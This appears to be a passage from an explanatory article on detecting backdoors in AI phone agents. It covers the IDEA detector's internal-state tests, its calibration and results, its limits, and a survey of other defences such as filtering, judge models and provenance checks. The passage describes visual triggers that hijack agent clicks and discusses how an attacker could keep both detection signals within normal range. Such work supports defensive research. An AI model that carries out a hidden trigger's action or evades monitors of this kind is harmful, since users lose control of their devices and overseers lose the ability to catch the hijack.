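IDEA examines the model's internal state just before the model writes the first token of its action. In the 3-billion-parameter test models, this state, called h₀, is a list of 2,048 numbers. An influence too weak to change the click can still affect h₀.

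The first check is how unusual the state is. From a set of clean steps, IDEA has already computed the average state, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that records how much the numbers normally vary and which of them vary together. The distance from normal is

s₀ = √((h₀ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁺ (h₀ − μ)),

where Σ⁺ is a form of inverse of Σ. This is called the Mahalanobis distance. IDEA sets a limit that only about 5% of clean steps exceed, and lets any action below it through without further checks. In the tests, 98% to 100% of the steps on which a backdoor fired were above the limit and went on to the full audit.

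IDEA then changes the instruction. It picks up to four other elements with visible text and writes an instruction for each, such as "Click on the 'Menu' element". It keeps only the instructions that make the model favour the named element more than before. For these, it measures how far the internal state moves and takes the median, S. If fewer than two instructions remain, it uses a typical value from clean steps instead.

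Next, IDEA restores the original instruction and selects the four screen regions that seem to influence the action most. It replaces the model's representation of each region in turn with that of a blurred copy and measures how far the state moves. E is the largest of these movements.

On an odd but harmless screen, both S and E tend to be large, so neither means much by itself. IDEA therefore compares them with clean steps that were equally unusual. It fits one line that predicts E from the distance and another that predicts S, both on logarithmic scales. Let u be how far E lies above its line and v how far S lies below its own, each measured in standard deviations of clean steps. The final score is

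ρ = √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²).

The score is high if one region has too much influence, the instruction has too little, or both. Negative values count as zero, so a normal result on one measure can't cancel out a warning on the other.

In one published example, the trigger was a banner that the agent had learned to click. The distance was 98.4, well above the limit of 52.2. Blurring one region moved the state by 101.3, but changing the instruction moved it by only 44.5. These values gave u = 4.10 and v = 9.46, so ρ was 10.3, far above the alarm threshold of 0.27. The threshold looks low because the first check has already cleared about 95% of clean steps.

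When IDEA raises an alarm, it passes the action and the most influential region to a person. It doesn't prompt the model to try again, because a backdoored model could repeat the action.

### What the false alarm guarantee covers

IDEA sets its alarm threshold using only clean steps, so the user needs no examples of an attack. Suppose the user has 299 clean steps that were not used in the earlier fitting, and wants a false alarm rate of at most 1%. IDEA scores these steps and uses the 297th smallest score as the threshold, which leaves two higher scores. A new clean step from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 300 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top three, which has a 3 in 300 chance, or 1%.

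This method is called split-conformal calibration. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but the 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn. Each user draws only one set and keeps its threshold, so the true rate varies between users. With 299 independent steps in the set, about 6% of users would have a true false alarm rate above 2%.

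Kou and colleagues repeated their tests with 20 divisions of the data. For each of the five backdoored models, the false alarm rate over all 20 was between 0.6% and 0.8%. In the worst single case, IDEA flagged 7 of 298 clean steps, or 2.3%. That is within what the guarantee allows, though some of it is probably due to chance in a small test set.

The guarantee also requires new steps to resemble the calibration steps. An organisation that calibrates IDEA on phone apps and then runs the agent on a bank's desktop software has no guarantee. The limited evidence on milder changes is encouraging. On apps that the models had never trained on, IDEA flagged 0.2% to 0.8% of clean steps. It flagged 0.5% to 0.9% after the researchers added noise, compressed the screenshots heavily, inverted their colours, or pasted in a harmless icon or banner. These were fairly easy tests, because none of the changes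 made the internal state more unusual in the way a trigger does.

### Results on five backdoored agents

Kou and colleagues trained five backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on steps from AndroidControl, poisoning 10% of the examples each time. All five would pass an audit of accuracy on clean steps, where each scored within one percentage point of the clean reference model.

The table compares IDEA with the distance check used alone, as a simple outlier test with its own 1% target. It includes only the triggered steps where the agent did what the attacker wanted.

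| Backdoor | Caught by outlier test | Caught by IDEA | IDEA's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon in the corner, agent clicks a fixed point | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.6% |
| Banner, agent clicks it | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Icon in the corner, agent types the attacker's text | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Icon in a random place, agent clicks it | 53.2% | 96.2% | 0.8% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 89.1% | 89.8% | 0.7% |

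For three of the backdoors, the extra work gains almost nothing, because the trigger pushes the internal state so far from normal that the outlier test is enough. IDEA matters most for the icon in a random place, which is the backdoor closest to VisualTrap. Clicking a small target somewhere on the screen is a grounding model's normal task, so the internal state stays close to normal, but it doesn't respond normally to a new instruction. The audit caught 96.5% of these steps using only the instruction test (v), compared with 43.5% using only the region test (u).

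The results are reversed for the pattern that covers the whole screen. Kou and colleagues trained that agent to keep following changed instructions while the trigger was present, so the instruction test caught only 17.8% of the steps. The region test caught 94.9%, even though no single region contained the whole trigger. A detector that used only one of the two tests would therefore have done very well on one backdoor and poorly on the other.

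Most of the older detectors in the comparison were nearly useless on agents. Those that alter the screenshot or measure the model's confidence caught fewer than 10% of the steps for every backdoor. One of them, TeCo, also took 13 to 15 seconds per step because it reruns the agent on up to 25 corrupted copies of the screenshot.

IDEA is much faster. The agent alone took 0.65 seconds per step on the researchers' hardware, and a typical clean step with IDEA took 0.67 to 0.68 seconds. A step that needed the full audit took about 1.4 seconds. On average, IDEA added 9% to 10% to the time of a clean step.

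A detector might respond to familiarity instead of the trigger, because the triggered screenshots came from recorded tasks that the models had partly trained on, while the clean test steps came from other tasks. The same researchers' trials with a clean model make this unlikely, because triggers that didn't fire raised hardly any extra alarms.

### Two models kept for the end

Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the formula for ρ after seeing how an earlier one performed on the five backdoors, so the table partly shows how well they fitted the method to known cases. They then fixed the formula and tested it on two models they had not used to design it.

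The first was another 3-billion-parameter model, whose trigger was a faint tile of noise repeated over the screen. IDEA caught 97.5% of the steps on which the backdoor fired, with a false alarm rate of 0.9%. The second was OS-Atlas-Base-7B, trained to click an icon in a random place. IDEA caught 88.3% of the steps on which that backdoor fired, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%.

A different simpler method beat IDEA on each model. The outlier test caught 99.8% on the first model but only 30.1% on the second, while the researchers' earlier formula caught 94.8% on the second but only 22.8% on the first. A user who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would therefore be better off with IDEA. The drop from 96.2% to 88.3% on the same type of backdoor suggests that results on unfamiliar models would be somewhat weaker than those in the table.

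### Does an alarm mean there is a backdoor?

A detector could score well by reacting to anything strange on the screen. To rule this out, the researchers showed triggers to models that should have ignored them. They tested six combinations of model and trigger, with 1,000 steps each. Three paired the clean reference model with a trigger, and the other three paired a backdoored model with a trigger made for a different backdoored model.

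In five of the six combinations, the model performed the action linked to the trigger on at most 0.7% of steps. IDEA flagged 0.8% to 1.2% of steps in four of these, close to its normal false alarm rate. It flagged 3.7% in the fifth, where the agent trained to type the attacker's text was shown an icon in a random place.

In the sixth combination, the model trained to click an icon saw the trigger of the model trained to type text. Both triggers happened to use the same icon, and the model clicked it on 89.9% of the steps. IDEA raised an alarm on 89.6%, so the alarms followed what the model did rather than which attack the trigger came from.

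An alarm still doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because IDEA would also flag a clean agent that a deceptive pop-up had taken over. Kou and colleagues did not show the clean model the banner, the trigger most like an ordinary pop-up, so we don't know how often this happens. Stopping the click is useful to the user in either case.

The region that IDEA reports can help reviewers check an alarm. Its centre was inside the trigger on 99% of correct alarms for the banner, 91% for the icon in a random place and 86% for the icon that led to a fixed click, but only 49% for the agent that typed text. The region rarely matched the trigger's outline, so it is only a rough guide to where to look.

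### How many of the alarms would be real?

A false alarm rate of 0.7% per step adds up over a task. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 15-step task is 1 − 0.993¹⁵, or about 10%. About one in ten harmless tasks would therefore stop and wait for a person.

True alarms are also rare if triggers are rare. For the next table, we assume that IDEA catches 97.2% of the steps on which a backdoor fires (its average over the five backdoors) and flags 0.7% of all other steps.

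| How often the backdoor fires | Real alarms per million steps | False alarms per million steps | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 100 | 9,720 | 6,930 | 58% |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 972 | 6,993 | 12% |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 97 | 6,999 | 1.4% |
| 1 step in 1,000,000 | 1 | 7,000 | 0.01% |

If the backdoor fires at one step in 10,000, a reviewer would see about 72 false alarms for every real one. Most reviewers would soon start approving flagged actions out of habit, and would probably approve the malicious one too. If the model is clean, as most downloaded models presumably are, every backdoor alarm is false.

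Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because IDEA already catches most attacks. If one step in 10,000 is an attack, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% before half the alarms were real. To guarantee that rate, the user would need at least 9,999 clean steps just to set the final threshold. A stricter threshold also misses more attacks. When Kou and colleagues halved their target false alarm rate to 0.5%, average detection fell from 97.2% to 84.4%, and detection of the full-screen pattern fell to 56.9%.

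It would be more practical to stop the agent only when an alarm coincides with a consequential action, such as a payment, a message or a deletion. Suppose such actions make up 2% of steps, and false alarms are no more common on them than elsewhere. A million steps would then produce 140 false alarms instead of 7,000. If every attack also aimed at such an action, 41% of these alarms would be real. A hijacked click on "Accept All" would still go through, but the software could log the alarm for someone to read later.

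False alarms are not fully independent, either. They all fall on the roughly 5% of clean steps that fail the first check, and IDEA flags about one in seven of those. An agent that often works with an unusual app might stop several times in a single task, while an agent on familiar screens might run for days without an alarm. The total number of false alarms would be the same, but they would affect fewer than 10% of tasks. A second alarm on the same screen therefore adds little evidence of a backdoor. Several alarms that point to the same icon in different apps would be much more suspicious.

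### What IDEA can't do yet

IDEA needs the model's weights, because it reads the internal state and replaces parts of the screenshot inside the model. Someone who uses an agent over the internet therefore can't run IDEA. The provider could, but that doesn't protect users if the provider has been compromised. Kou and colleagues think repeated queries could approximate the two tests on a closed model, but would take more time and give noisier measurements. They haven't built this version.

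The user also has to collect clean steps. With 400 for calibration, IDEA caught 95.2% of the clicks on the icon in a random place and 88.3% of the steps triggered by the pattern over the whole screen. With 200, it caught 89.1% and 71.5%, and the simple outlier test did better on the pattern. IDEA also needs separate clean steps, probably around 500, to learn the average state. An organisation could record about 900 steps in a day or two, but would have to be sure that no trigger appeared in them.

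The main test put all five backdoors in one small model. Kou and colleagues tried only two backdoors on larger models. They tested the icon in a random place only on OS-Atlas-Base-7B, and the icon that leads to a fixed click on three models with 7 billion parameters, including OS-Atlas. The fixed-click test used a less strict division of the data. In that test, IDEA caught at least 99.9% on two of the models and 92.1% on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, where the outlier test caught 100%. IDEA's false alarm rates were 1.2% to 2.3%, above the 1% target on all three models. Every model in the study comes from the Qwen family, so it is unknown whether IDEA works on others.

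None of the test models had a backdoor triggered by a notification or one that picks an action to suit the screen, and both could be difficult to catch. A harmful action close to what the user asked for might change with a new instruction almost as a clean action does. A backdoor that only slows the agent down leaves the action correct, so there may be no loss of control to measure.

An attacker who knows how IDEA works could try to keep both effects within the normal range. The whole-screen pattern shows that an attacker can defeat one of the two tests, the instruction test. Nobody has tested an attack designed to defeat both at once, and Kou and colleagues claim no robustness against one. Such an attack would have to let new instructions change the agent's behaviour as they would in a clean agent, and depend on no single region of the screen, while still making the agent do the wrong thing.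 These requirements constrain the attacker, but many defences have seemed sound until someone designed an attack against them.

### Cleaning the screenshot first

Filtering software slightly alters every screenshot before the model sees it, to try to destroy any trigger without having to detect it. Li and colleagues tested filtering on their own attack, which hides a faint pattern in the image. On one set of photographs, JPEG compression lowered the attack success rate from 66.9% to 58.3%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 89.5% to 75.0%. Two smoothing filters changed the attack success rate by less than 2 percentage points on each of the three sets tested.

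Compression may reduce an agent's accuracy less on real screens. When Kou and colleagues heavily compressed phone screenshots to check for false alarms, clean accuracy fell by only about one point. They didn't measure whether compression stopped the triggers, which a user would need to know. Blurring the whole screen lowered clean accuracy more, by 2 to 11 points depending on the model.

An accident in the same study shows how a change to the image can disable a trigger. When the researchers first tested the model with the repeated noise tile, they forgot to shrink the screenshots as they had in training. The backdoor fired on none of the 1,000 triggered steps, mainly because the model performed worse overall. It got only 60.1% of clean steps right, compared with 89.6% in an earlier check with properly sized screenshots.

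If the trigger's location is known, the software could hide that part of the screen. Luo and colleagues consider masking notifications, which should stop the app icons from working as triggers. But phone agents sometimes need to read notifications, for example to copy a login code.

### Asking a second model

A different model could also check each action. In the simplest version, both models get the same screenshot and instruction, and a disagreement raises an alarm. Ordinary mistakes would cause too many false alarms for this to be practical at every step. If each model gets 86% of steps right and their mistakes are independent, both are right on only 74% of steps. They would disagree on up to 26% of clean steps, dozens of times IDEA's false alarm rate. More accurate models would disagree less, and the check would make more sense for payments than for every click. Luo and colleagues also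 note that running a second model puts a heavy load on a phone.

The second model could instead judge whether the action looks reasonable. In *AdapAction*, this caught nearly all the backdoors that always produced the same action but missed those that chose an action to fit the screen. The judge should at least be a separate model from the agent. When Kou and colleagues asked each backdoored model whether its own screenshot or action was suspicious, it caught 48.1% of the steps where the trigger was the banner and at most 2.8% with any other trigger.

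A checker that needs less computation could learn to recognise a backdoored agent from records of its actions. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) tested such detectors on six language models. They were right 92.7% of the time on the model they had learned from, but 49.2% of the time on the others, which is no better than chance. This fits IDEA's weaker calibration on UI-TARS. Any of these detectors will probably need recalibrating for each new model.

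*Lie Detector* (2025) compares two models from independent providers and uses their differences to reconstruct possible triggers. An auditor can run this search before anyone relies on either model, and doesn't need a model that is known to be clean. However, two models trained on the same poisoned public dataset could share a backdoor, which would leave less difference to find.

Software can also monitor the agent's reasoning if the agent writes it out. InertiaGuard, the detector in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), looks for a point where the model changes its answer sharply without showing much uncertainty. In the paper's example, a model correctly recognises a stop sign, but a trigger then causes it to reason its way to a different answer. The method was designed for models that answer questions about images. It would have little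 to detect in an agent that outputs only coordinates, or in a modular agent that writes a correct plan but clicks in the wrong place.

### Checking where the model came from

Provenance checks happen before anyone runs the agent, so they cause no false alarms while it works. The model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) attaches a signature that covers the full list of a model's files. Checking the signature would reveal that an attacker had swapped a good checkpoint for a poisoned copy, but not that the model was poisoned before signing.

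Few developers seem to check the models they use. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had publicly flagged. Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of them, in more than 21,000 places. In the recurring patterns of code that used the models, the researchers found no sign that anyone verified where a model came from. Most of the scanner's warnings concern hidden changes to a model's structure or files that can run malicious code. The scanner would probably not flag a backdoor learned from poisoned screenshots, so developers would have even less reason to hesitate before using the model.

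Provenance could be more useful after someone has found a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues traced 419 models that other people had fine-tuned from the flagged ones. With reliable records, a warning about one poisoned checkpoint could reach everyone who had built on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes ways to infer a model's ancestry without records, but says people can get around them. Luo and colleagues think stricter checks would reduce the risk from poisoned models but require coordination across the industry.
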